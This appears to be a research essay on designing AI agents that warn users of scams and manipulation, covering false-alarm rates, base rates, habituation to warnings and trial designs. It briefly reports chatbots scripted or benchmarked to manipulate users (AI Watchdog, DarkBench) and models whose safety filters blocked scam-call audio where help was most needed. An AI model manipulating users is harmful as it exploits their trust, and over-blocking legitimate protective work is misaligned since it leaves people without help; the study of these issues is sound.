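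Experiments have neglected honest conversations almost as much. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a study that included them and also looked at how people respond when the detector is wrong. However, its participants evaluated example conversations, which is easier than judging one's own because there is no friendship or bargain to lose. A better test would have some people talk with an honest adviser themselves, to see whether warnings make them more discerning or only more suspicious.

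Finally, the researchers decided who got a protective agent, and participants had no reason to think they could turn it off, as people can at home. If dismissible warnings reduce compliance by 18 points among people who have them, but only a third of users leave them on, the average reduction across all users is six points. It could be smaller, because the people who keep the agent may be the cautious ones who need it least. Researchers could measure this by adding an off switch to the next experiment and recording who uses it, and whether they do so just before complying with the chatbot.

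## How many false alarms users would tolerate

People will probably turn off a protective agent, or stop listening to it, if it gives too many false alarms. How many they will tolerate depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes them and how much harm a correct warning prevents. Even an agent that judges most messages correctly can be wrong in most of its warnings, because most messages are honest.

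### Why most warnings could be wrong

A detector's hit rate is the share of manipulative messages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages it flags. Users mainly notice its precision, which also depends on the base rate. If a share *q* of messages are manipulative, and the detector flags a share *d* of these and a share *f* of honest ones, its precision is

*qd* / [*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

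When manipulation is rare, honest messages so outnumber manipulative ones that even a small *f* produces more false alarms than correct warnings. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

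Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In a hypothetical small office, computers make a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If the software caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 of the other entries, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

The dog in AI Watchdog had an easier job, because more than a third of the chatbot's replies were meant to be manipulative. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it barked on average at 8.7 of the 10 manipulative replies and 4.1 of the 18 honest ones, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. That is a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, and about 68% of the barks were right. With the same error rates, the dog would do much worse where manipulation is rarer:

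| Manipulative replies | Barks per 100 replies | Barks that are right | False-alarm rate needed for half to be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 in 100, as in the experiment | 46 | 68% | 49% |
| 10 in 100 | 29 | 30% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 23 | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23 | 0.4% | 0.09% |

If one reply in 100 were manipulative, someone who read 50 replies a day would get about 12 warnings a day, but a correct one only about every two days. Catching more manipulation would hardly help, because even if the AI never missed any, only 4.3% of its warnings would be correct. To make half the warnings correct, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 23% to 0.9%.

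They could also have the agent examine fewer messages. With the dog's error rates, half the warnings would be right if about one message in five were manipulative. That might be true of messages from strangers who ask for money, but probably not of a family group chat. Google's scam detector already examines fewer calls by ignoring those from the user's contacts.

Nobody knows how often chatbots' everyday replies are manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a benchmark that found manipulative patterns in about half of its conversations with 14 models, but its prompts were designed to bring out such behaviour. If half of everyday replies were manipulative, about 80% of the personal AI's warnings would be correct, but it would flag more than half of what the user read.

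The experiment's script is also an imperfect guide to which warnings were correct. Two of the researchers checked a sample of replies without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 88% of the replies that were supposed to contain it and in 2% of those that were not. If those rates also held for the group with dismissible warnings, between 59% and 71% of that group's warnings were correct.

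### When a warning is worth giving

The rule for when to hold a payment works for warnings too. Let *p* be the chance that a message is manipulative, *L* what the user would lose by going along with it, *h* how much a warning lowers the chance that they do, and *c* the cost of a false alarm in time and annoyance. The agent should warn when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *hL*).

AI Watchdog's dismissible warnings reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, so *h* could be 0.18. The dollar values below are illustrative. If the possible loss is $1,000 and a false alarm costs $2, the agent should warn whenever the chance of manipulation is above 1.1%. If a false alarm costs $10, perhaps because the user hangs up on an honest caller, the threshold is 5.3%. For a possible loss of $100, the thresholds rise to 10% and 36%.

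By this rule, users should tolerate many false alarms about expensive scams, but far fewer about a salesperson's flattery. The rule applies to each warning separately. Even if 68% of an agent's warnings are right, some may have almost no chance of being right, and the agent should drop those.

The weak point is *h*, because the 18-point reduction comes from people who heard about 13 warnings in one session, most of them correct. Nobody has measured how people respond after a month in which 96% of the warnings were false, but they would presumably pay less attention. If *h* fell to 0.02, the thresholds for a $1,000 loss would rise from 1.1% and 5.3% to 9% and 33%.

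Each false alarm therefore weakens later warnings, in addition to wasting the time that Herley counted. Suppose the user will face one $1,000 scam this year, and each false alarm reduces *h* by 1% of its value, or 0.0018. Each false alarm then adds $1.80 to the expected loss from that scam, almost as much as the $2 of annoyance.

### The boy who cried wolf

Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect. People affected by it may still notice every warning but no longer believe any of them. This differs from habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a signal because they have seen it so often.

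Attackers can exploit false alarms. Axelsson mentions old security lore, in print by 1948, that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A scammer could similarly send harmless messages that set off a few warnings before asking for money.

Axelsson thought that most people would stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. He drew on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on computer break-ins.

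Other studies suggest that trust declines more gradually. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a task while responding to alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were right. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

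Some professionals cope well with frequent false alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts about possible collisions between aircraft, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and did not ignore more of the true ones. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the alert. A user who can easily check a warning, for instance by phoning the bank, might also tolerate more mistakes than one who has to rely on the agent.

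Doctors are a less encouraging example. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about prescriptions. Many of these overrides were probably sensible, since an alert may concern a drug combination the doctor chose deliberately and is monitoring.

Research on automation also distinguishes between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on without checking when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. A user whose agent keeps flagging honest callers may therefore also stop assuming that a call is safe when the agent gives no warning.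 This has some benefit, since scammers can exploit that assumption.

#### Putting a number on it

The experiment with students suggests a rough way to estimate the tolerable rate. Suppose that people respond to warnings in proportion to how often they are right, so that *h* is 0.18 when 68% are right, 0.09 when 34% are right, and so on. The table shows what share of warnings must be right for the benefits to outweigh the costs, if all warnings are equally likely to be right:

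| Possible loss | Cost of a false alarm | If *h* stays at 0.18 | If *h* falls with precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $2 | 1.1% | 8% |
| $1,000 | $10 | 5.3% | 18% |
| $100 | $2 | 10% | 24% |
| $100 | $10 | 36% | 45% |

If one message in 100 is manipulative, the dog's warnings would be right 3.8% of the time. That is good enough for the first row if people keep responding as they did in the experiment, but not if they respond less when a smaller share of warnings is right. In that case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 23% to about 10% for the first row and about 1% for the last.

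These figures depend on made-up costs and on how students responded to alarms in a laboratory. People may respond more readily to a warning about their savings, even from an agent that is often wrong. Still, Axelsson's limit, that at most half of alarms be false, seems too strict for serious scams but may be about right for everyday pressure.

### When people disagree about what is manipulative

A false-alarm rate only makes sense if people can agree on which alarms are false. For DISARM, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies from the manipulative chatbot. Smith and colleagues report the two researchers' agreement as kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49, which is moderate. When an AI model labelled the same replies, its agreement with the researchers was only 0.01 to 0.11.

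If each judge called half of the replies manipulative, two judges would agree on 50% of replies by chance. The two people's scores would then correspond to agreement on about 68% to 74% of replies, and the model's scores to 51% to 55%. An agent that perfectly copied one of these people would still seem wrong to the other on at least a quarter of replies.

The two coders who checked AI Watchdog's script agreed much better on whether a reply was manipulative (kappa 0.78). AI Watchdog's chatbot was more blatant, whereas Smith and colleagues had made theirs subtler after early test users saw through it. Some tactics were still harder to judge than others. Both coders recognised all 12 sampled replies with harmful advice, but of the eight meant to slip in an unrelated topic, one coder recognised seven and the other five.

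AI models can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) used Claude and GPT-4o to label the scammer's tactics in invented Chinese phone calls. The two models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94, while two people who labelled about a tenth of the test calls reached only 0.69. The models may share tendencies that people lack, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check.

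An agent could avoid some of these disputes by describing what happened ("She has asked you for money three times this week") instead of giving an opinion ("She is manipulating you"). Users could also choose which tactics they want to hear about, since someone who enjoys flattery and recognizes it might reasonably regard every warning about it as a false alarm.

### How accurate detectors are

Most published tests used models that are now out of date. To choose AI Watchdog's classifier, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine open-weight models on the same kind of scripted conversation. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged about 5% of honest replies but missed half of the manipulative ones. Another caught every manipulative reply but flagged 90% of the honest ones. They chose Llama 3.3, which flagged about 8% of honest replies in this comparison but 23% in the group with dismissible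 warnings.

Phone scams are easier to define than flattery, but older models made many mistakes on them too. Kim and colleagues tested models on excerpts from calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors and calls in which a real police officer issued a summons. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20% of the police excerpts, Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 66%. The paper's figures are half as large because they are shares of all the excerpts, including the scams.

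A much smaller Korean model trained on such calls wrongly flagged only about 2% of honest calls and missed about 2% of scams. That is a big improvement, but if one call in 100 were a scam, only a third of its warnings would be right. It was also trained on only one kind of honest call, so it might do worse with calls from a hospital or a debt collector.

#### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting to hear more of a call reduces false alarms but delays the warning. In one of the older tests by Shen and colleagues, the model warned about a fake police officer at the sixth utterance, when he mentioned credit card fraud. When the model could answer "uncertain", it warned at the tenth, when he asked for the victim's identity card details.

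Newer detectors need less time. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works from the sound of a call, without a transcript. The detector first scores a call after 10 seconds and updates the score every two seconds. A randomly chosen scam call scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 95% of the time after 10 seconds, 98% after 20 and 99.6% after a minute.

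Given the whole call, the detector could miss about 3% of scams while wrongly flagging about 3% of honest calls. If one call in 100 were a scam, about 23% of its warnings would be right. By the rough estimate above, that is accurate enough when the possible loss is $1,000.

But these calls were computer-generated, and they seem to have been unusually easy to tell apart. When the researchers combined three versions of a crude model that used only call length, the combination ranked scams above honest calls 86% of the time. Real scams would be harder to identify by length. On a larger set of Mandarin calls, the detector classified only 71% correctly. Vo and colleagues advise against using such scores to block calls automatically.

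A perfect score on a small test is not very informative either. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from transcripts of 100 calls, caught 98% of the scams and raised no false alarms. Even if all 100 calls had been honest, a model that wrongly flags up to about 3% of honest calls could plausibly have flagged none of them. Models did worse with audio, mainly because their safety filters blocked calls with swearing, threats or fake police officers, which are the calls where a user most needs help.

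Lee and colleagues tested whether a detector could warn before the scammer asked for money. They set the alarm to go off in no more than 10% of calls that never reached such a request. In calls where the scammer first asked for personal information, their best detector warned at least one turn ahead 75% of the time, though there were only 40 such calls. Every call in the test was a scam, so the 10% limit doesn't measure how often an honest caller would set off the alarm.

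None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes but would still sometimes have to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to alarms about computer break-ins, because acting on every alarm costs too much when intruders are rare, and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

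A protective agent could wait until it had flagged several messages from the same person before warning the user. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is manipulative in every message, and that the agent has the dog's error rates. If it warned only when it had flagged both of the first two messages, 13% of its warnings would be right, compared with under 4% if it warned after flagging the first. If it waited until it had flagged the first three, 37% would be right. This assumes that its mistakes are independent, which is too optimistic, because a friend whose sense of humour confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again. Waiting would also work much better against a slow romance scam than against a ten-minute call from a fake bank.

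### Warnings that protect the company

The company that gives the warnings may want more of them than the user does, because false alarms mostly burden the user. If the company can also blame users who ignored a warning, it has a reason to warn about everything.

British banks have some of this incentive, though the current refund rules limit it. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud within the United Kingdom. The Payment Systems Regulator first set the refund limit at £415,000 per claim but lowered it to £85,000 before the rules took effect. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, and may deduct up to £100 from each refund.

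A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent. Linklaters' *The PSR's final decision on fighting APP scams has landed* explains that customers must "have regard to interventions" by their bank or the police, such as warnings and paused payments. They must also report the scam promptly and answer reasonable questions. But the bank has to prove gross negligence, for instance by showing that the customer ignored what the regulator called "specific, tailored warnings" (quoted in ClearScore's *APP scam reimbursement*). A generic message shown before every payment is therefore unlikely to save the bank money.

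Banks do not find this exception easy to use. In City AM's *Cutting bank transfer fraud refund limit not enough, industry warns regulator*, a lobbyist calls the guidance on proving gross negligence "incredibly vague". Frontier Economics found that in the first year, firms refused about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. Some firms refused none on these grounds, while one refused over 25%. In the first quarter of 2026, firms refused about 1,700 claims, or 2%, for the same reason, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

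Shifting the blame is therefore not a strong reason for most British banks to warn too much, but the refunds themselves may be a stronger one. Suppose a customer is about to send £1,000, and the sending bank would have to refund £500 if the payment were fraudulent. If a false alarm costs the bank 10p and takes £2 worth of the customer's time, and *h* is 0.18, the bank gains from warning whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.1%. If we count the customer's time and the whole loss, the threshold should be about 1.2%, roughly ten times higher.

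Banks do not seem to have flooded customers with warnings. Frontier Economics reports that many have made their warnings more targeted, and that the extra obstacles mainly affect riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also found no evidence that the promise of refunds had made customers careless, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about it. The rules may still change. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, after finding that some victims' losses still go unrefunded.

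The maker of a personal AI could have the opposite incentive. If the company doesn't have to pay for scams the AI misses, its main worry is that annoyed users will leave, so it may design the AI to warn too rarely. Users notice every false alarm but may never learn about the manipulation the AI missed. Making the company pay for misses would correct this, but could lead to too many warnings.

A sensible compromise would let a company blame a user for ignoring a warning only if the company could show how often such warnings had been right. It would be unfair to call a user grossly negligent for ignoring an agent whose warnings were wrong 96% of the time.

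### Measuring the tolerable rate

Researchers could measure people's tolerance directly by varying how often an agent's warnings are right. With participants' consent, they could give four groups an agent whose warnings were right 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and a fifth group no agent. After several weeks, they would stage a manipulation attempt and compare how many people in each group went along with it, which would show how *h* changes with precision.

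Every group with an agent should get the same number of warnings, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the errors or to the interruptions. Additional groups could get more or fewer warnings with the same share of false alarms. If compliance fell by 18 points in one group and 9 in another, researchers would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

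Researchers could also measure how much false alarms bother people. They could offer people money to accept one more false alarm a week and see how much money it takes, or let them adjust the agent's sensitivity and record the setting they choose. The results will probably differ between a buzz during a chat with a bot and an alarm during a call with one's mother.

To estimate the base rate of manipulative messages, researchers could ask volunteers to donate a random sample of their messages and have several people judge whether each one is manipulative. The volunteers should judge them too, since they know things about the senders that strangers don't.

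Finally, developers should test detectors on many more honest conversations. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.9%, they would need to test it on about 330 of them without a false alarm. Developers should also report how many false alarms a typical user would get each week, because a score from a test in which half the calls are scams is almost useless for predicting that.

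If people still heed an agent whose warnings are right only 5% of the time, designers can let it warn about any risk of a large loss. But if most people ignore the warnings once half of them are wrong, as Axelsson expected, the agent should warn about almost nothing except likely scams.

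## Whether repeated warnings stop being noticed

Users could stop noticing warnings even from an agent that never raised a false alarm, because people look less closely at almost anything they see repeatedly. This habituation, unlike the distrust that follows false alarms, can affect users who would believe the warning if they read it.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that people habituate to warnings because the brain forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with this model and, if they seem similar, relies on the model and pays less attention to what is on the screen. People may not know that this is happening. The paper adds that habituation doesn't depend on anything good or bad following the warning, so it can happen even when every warning is correct. But it also describes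 habituation as filtering out things that have not mattered in the past, so a warning that has visibly saved someone's money may keep their attention for longer.

### What repetition does to attention

Early studies mostly inferred habituation from people's behaviour. Researchers at Brigham Young University measured it more directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from blood flow. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, then fell further. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested 12 such changes. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark,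 turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or grow as it appeared.

These experiments took place in single sessions, so they could not show whether attention recovers overnight. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 15 people went into the scanner on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Twenty of the warnings looked the same every time, while the other 20 changed appearance with each showing. The researchers also tracked the participants' eye movements.

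On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. By the next morning it had risen by about 0.37, only around half of that drop.

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in attention by about a third within a day, but only by about a fifth over the week. Vance and colleagues call the benefit substantial, though it looks modest by this measure. Attention to the changing warnings also recovered no better overnight than attention to the unchanging ones.

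### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

People can look less at a warning and still heed it, just as someone who recognises a fire alarm can leave the building without studying it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured what people did.

Students installed and ranked three Android apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose course credit if they broke them too often.

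The 102 students who stayed for at least seven days saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed every time for the other 47, with the researchers introducing a new set of designs every four days.

| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same appearance | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

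Changing how the warnings looked prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of at least a day, although the evidence for this was weaker.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. No one suffered any harm from installing a risky app, so the students may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. About two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, so students learned that continuing was usually fine. Students who rejected an app also had to find another one, and may have become impatient.

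On the first point, Vance and colleagues reply that nobody in either group suffered any harm, yet students with changing warnings stayed more careful. The harmless permissions and the need to find another app were also the same for both groups. These shared conditions can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, and flipping a warning over or changing its colour doesn't make it more believable. But they could help explain why students with changing warnings also became less careful. That 11-point decline could reflect habituation, distrust or boredom.

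### Habituation to ordinary notifications

Phones show far more ordinary notifications than warnings. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of about 40,000 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. If people habituate to these, they may also pay less attention to a warning they have never seen, because it looks similar.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people online. Participants looked at images of Batman on what they thought were live websites and sorted them into drawings and photographs. After each image, they had to click "continue" on a notification about their score. Half of them saw a security message after the first image, before any of these notifications, and the rest saw it after 14 of them. The percentages below come from the researchers' estimated odds:

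| Security message | Continued when it came first | Continued after 14 notifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for the user's location, very similar to the notification | 25% | 46% |
| Request to install a browser extension, fairly similar | 25% | 39% |
| Offer to save a program, different | 3% | 3% |
| Offer to open a spreadsheet containing macros, different | 13% | 8% |

Tiredness probably wasn't the cause. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and they responded to it no faster after 14 notifications than at the start.

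The evidence that appearance alone made the difference is weaker. People were already wary of the two dissimilar messages when they came first, perhaps because saving a program or running macros seemed more dangerous. The result for the extension request was also only just significant, in a test that looked for an effect in one direction. But Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) later published a larger project under the same main title, with two field experiments and an fMRI study. They again found that habituation spread from notifications to warnings, and that making warnings look different or require a different kind of response reduced this spread. They argue that it can happen even when people consciously know the difference.

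This is a problem for general assistants such as Dots and Muse. An assistant that reports on bills, deliveries and appointments all day may become the app that sends its user the most messages. If its scam warnings look like its other notifications, the user may swipe them away like delivery updates. Scam warnings should have a distinct look and sound, and perhaps require a different gesture, such as holding a button down instead of tapping it.

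### Warnings that interrupt

People may disregard a warning because of when it appears, even if they have seen few before. In *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), 24 people in an fMRI scanner learned which app permissions were malicious, then accepted or rejected a series of permission warnings. They disregarded 7.4% of warnings when they had nothing else to do. They disregarded 22.9% when the warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, but only 8.8% when it appeared just after they had recalled the code.

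The researchers call this dual-task interference, in which two tasks done at once disrupt each other, even if both are simple. A brain region involved in recalling facts was less active when the warning interrupted another task, and people who showed a larger drop in that activity tended to disregard more warnings. This experiment may exaggerate the problem for a protective agent, since participants had to remember which permissions were bad, while a warning such as "Likely scam" requires no such recall.

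Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers to test a message from Chrome that offered to remove unwanted software. They showed it to 856 people at one of nine moments. Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016) reports the results:

| When the message appeared | Disregarded it |
| --- | --- |
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for a file to process | 24% |
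| After a video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When switching websites | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During a video | 79% |
| While transferring a confirmation code | 87% |

People in this experiment were most likely to ignore a warning at a moment that closely resembles a scam, because fake bank employees often ask their victims to read out a security code. A just-in-time warning would appear at that moment.

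But a warning about a fake bank call often can't be delayed the way the Chrome message could. In the Chrome experiment, people heeded 22% of warnings that appeared while they were typing and 78% of those that appeared while they were waiting for a page. With those rates, delaying a warning until the better moment helps unless the chance that the harm will happen first is above 72%. In the scanner, people heeded 77% of interrupting warnings and 91% of those shown just after a task. With those rates, delaying helps only if that chance is below about 15%.

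An agent could therefore wait when a chatbot flatters its user, or when an online girlfriend first mentions an investment. During a fake bank call it should warn promptly, but it could do so in the few seconds while the banking app loads rather than while the user is typing the amount. A forced pause, like Android's 30-second wait, creates a break when there isn't one.

Interrupting people with warnings can still work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that dismissible warnings from a cartoon dog reduced compliance, though their study covered only a single session.

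### Varying the warning without making it easy to fake

Poonsiriwong and colleagues deliberately made the dog bark the same way every time, because a consistent signal is easy to recognise. Habituation research gives a good reason to vary the signal, but users who expect the alarm to look different each time are less likely to notice a criminal's imitation.

One compromise is to keep a few features fixed, such as a distinctive sound, and vary the rest. Unlike a browser in 2018, a personal AI can also write a new and specific warning for each conversation, such as "He has now asked for the code twice." But the experiments varied colours, symbols and movement, and a user who has stopped looking won't notice better wording. The agent probably has to change how the warning looks or sounds for better wording to help.

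### A weekly limit

Vance advised designers to be "as judicious as possible with the number of warnings they present" (quoted by Bolkan (2018) in *Research*). An agent could do this by not warning about small matters, or by limiting itself to a few alerts a week.

Suppose a user gets 1,000 messages a week, including replies from chatbots, and ten of them are manipulative. One is a serious attempt to get money or passwords, and nine are minor, such as flattery from a salesperson. The agent flags 90% of manipulative messages and 2% of honest ones, and about a tenth of its false alarms look serious. Over ten weeks it would produce 288 alerts, or about 29 a week, slightly more than the students saw. Only 29 of the 288 would warn of something that looked serious, and nine of those would be correct.

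The table compares three policies over the ten weeks: showing every alert, showing only serious alerts, up to three a week, or showing every serious alert and putting the minor ones in a weekly summary. The estimates of how many warnings the user would heed assume that people respond like the students who saw unchanging warnings, whose odds of heeding fell by about 2.7% with each warning.

| | Every alert | Serious alerts, at most three a week | All serious alerts, with a summary of the rest |
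| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interruptions per week | 29 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Serious attempts that draw a warning, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Minor manipulation that draws an immediate warning, out of 90 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of heeding a warning by the end | 55% | 81% | 79% |
| Serious attempts heeded at that rate | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The 55% may be too high an estimate for the agent that shows everything, because it is the students' rate after three weeks, and that rate might have kept falling.

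The strict limit does only slightly better than no limit. If serious alerts come at random, about a third of weeks will bring more than three, and the agent would suppress about a fifth of its serious alerts overall, including two of the nine correct ones. A scammer could also use up the limit with decoy messages on Monday and make the real attempt on Tuesday. A better rule is to limit only minor alerts and let serious ones through at any time.

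Staying silent about the 90 minor manipulations also has drawbacks. A summary on Sunday would come too late to prevent a purchase on Wednesday, and slow manipulation may consist entirely of messages that seem minor. The agent should therefore keep count of the messages it doesn't warn about, and treat the tenth guilt-trip from the same person as more serious than the first.

The limit also covers only the agent's own alerts. At 26 notifications a day, the user would still see about 180 a week from other apps, so the agent's three warnings could go unnoticed if they looked like the others.

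### Whether habituation will defeat protective agents

There is strong reason to expect people to stop noticing warnings from an agent that gives several a day. Attention starts to fall by the second warning, recovers only partly overnight, and may already be low because of other apps. People can't just decide to keep paying attention, because the process is largely unconscious. Even when the warnings' design changed, the students rejected fewer risky apps after three weeks. In the British payment experiment, messages about losses and social norms stopped working by the third payment.

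Varying the warnings and giving fewer of them can both slow this decline, but giving fewer probably helps more. At the students' rate of decline, adherence would fall to 55% after about 70 unchanging warnings or about 157 changing ones. At five warnings per weekday, that would take three weeks with unchanging warnings and about six with changing ones. At three warnings a week, it would take five months and a year, respectively. These estimates extrapolate a long way from a three-week experiment, and they ignore any extra recovery during the longer gaps between warnings, so an agent that rarely warns might do better still.

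Chrome provides some support for this. Its redesigned certificate warning was about as effective several months after its release as at the beginning, and most people presumably saw it far less often than five times a day. The large survey of browser users also found that habituation was only one of many reasons for bad decisions. So people will probably stop noticing an agent that comments on every compliment and sales pitch, but not one that interrupts a few times a month about money, passwords or someone who keeps asking for them. Everyday manipulation is harder to warn people about, because it is too common for the warnings to stay rare.

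### A trial long enough to tell

A trial would have to last about six months. At three warnings a week, people would see 78 warnings in that time, slightly more than the students saw in three weeks. Researchers could randomly assign people to get three or 20 warnings a week, with a fixed or changing appearance, which makes four groups. A fifth group would have no agent.

Random assignment matters because people who receive many warnings may differ from those who receive few. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails that a university sent to its staff. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. The first click itself raised the chance of another by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage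 points.

A trial meant to separate habituation from distrust should give only correct warnings. With participants' consent, researchers could send harmless manipulative messages at unannounced times and have the agent warn only about those. They would record how long participants looked at each warning, whether they remembered and believed it, and what they did. They should also note whether the warning interrupted a call, typing or nothing.

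The last warning should have a completely new design for half of each group. If people look at it for longer and heed it more often, habituation was the problem. If they look at it but carry on anyway, they had probably stopped believing the agent or caring about its warnings.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 76% and 66% adherence, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, or 1,600 in total. Roughly a quarter of the students dropped out within about a week, so researchers should recruit at least 2,100.

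The most useful comparison is between people who have seen the same number of warnings at different rates. Those who get 20 a week reach their 78th warning in the fourth week, and those who get three a week reach it in the twenty-sixth. If the slower group is still much more likely to heed that warning, long gaps let attention recover, and an agent that rarely warns could work for years. If heeding has declined equally in both groups, spacing out the warnings only postpones the problem, and even an agent that rarely warns would eventually need another way to get its user's attention.
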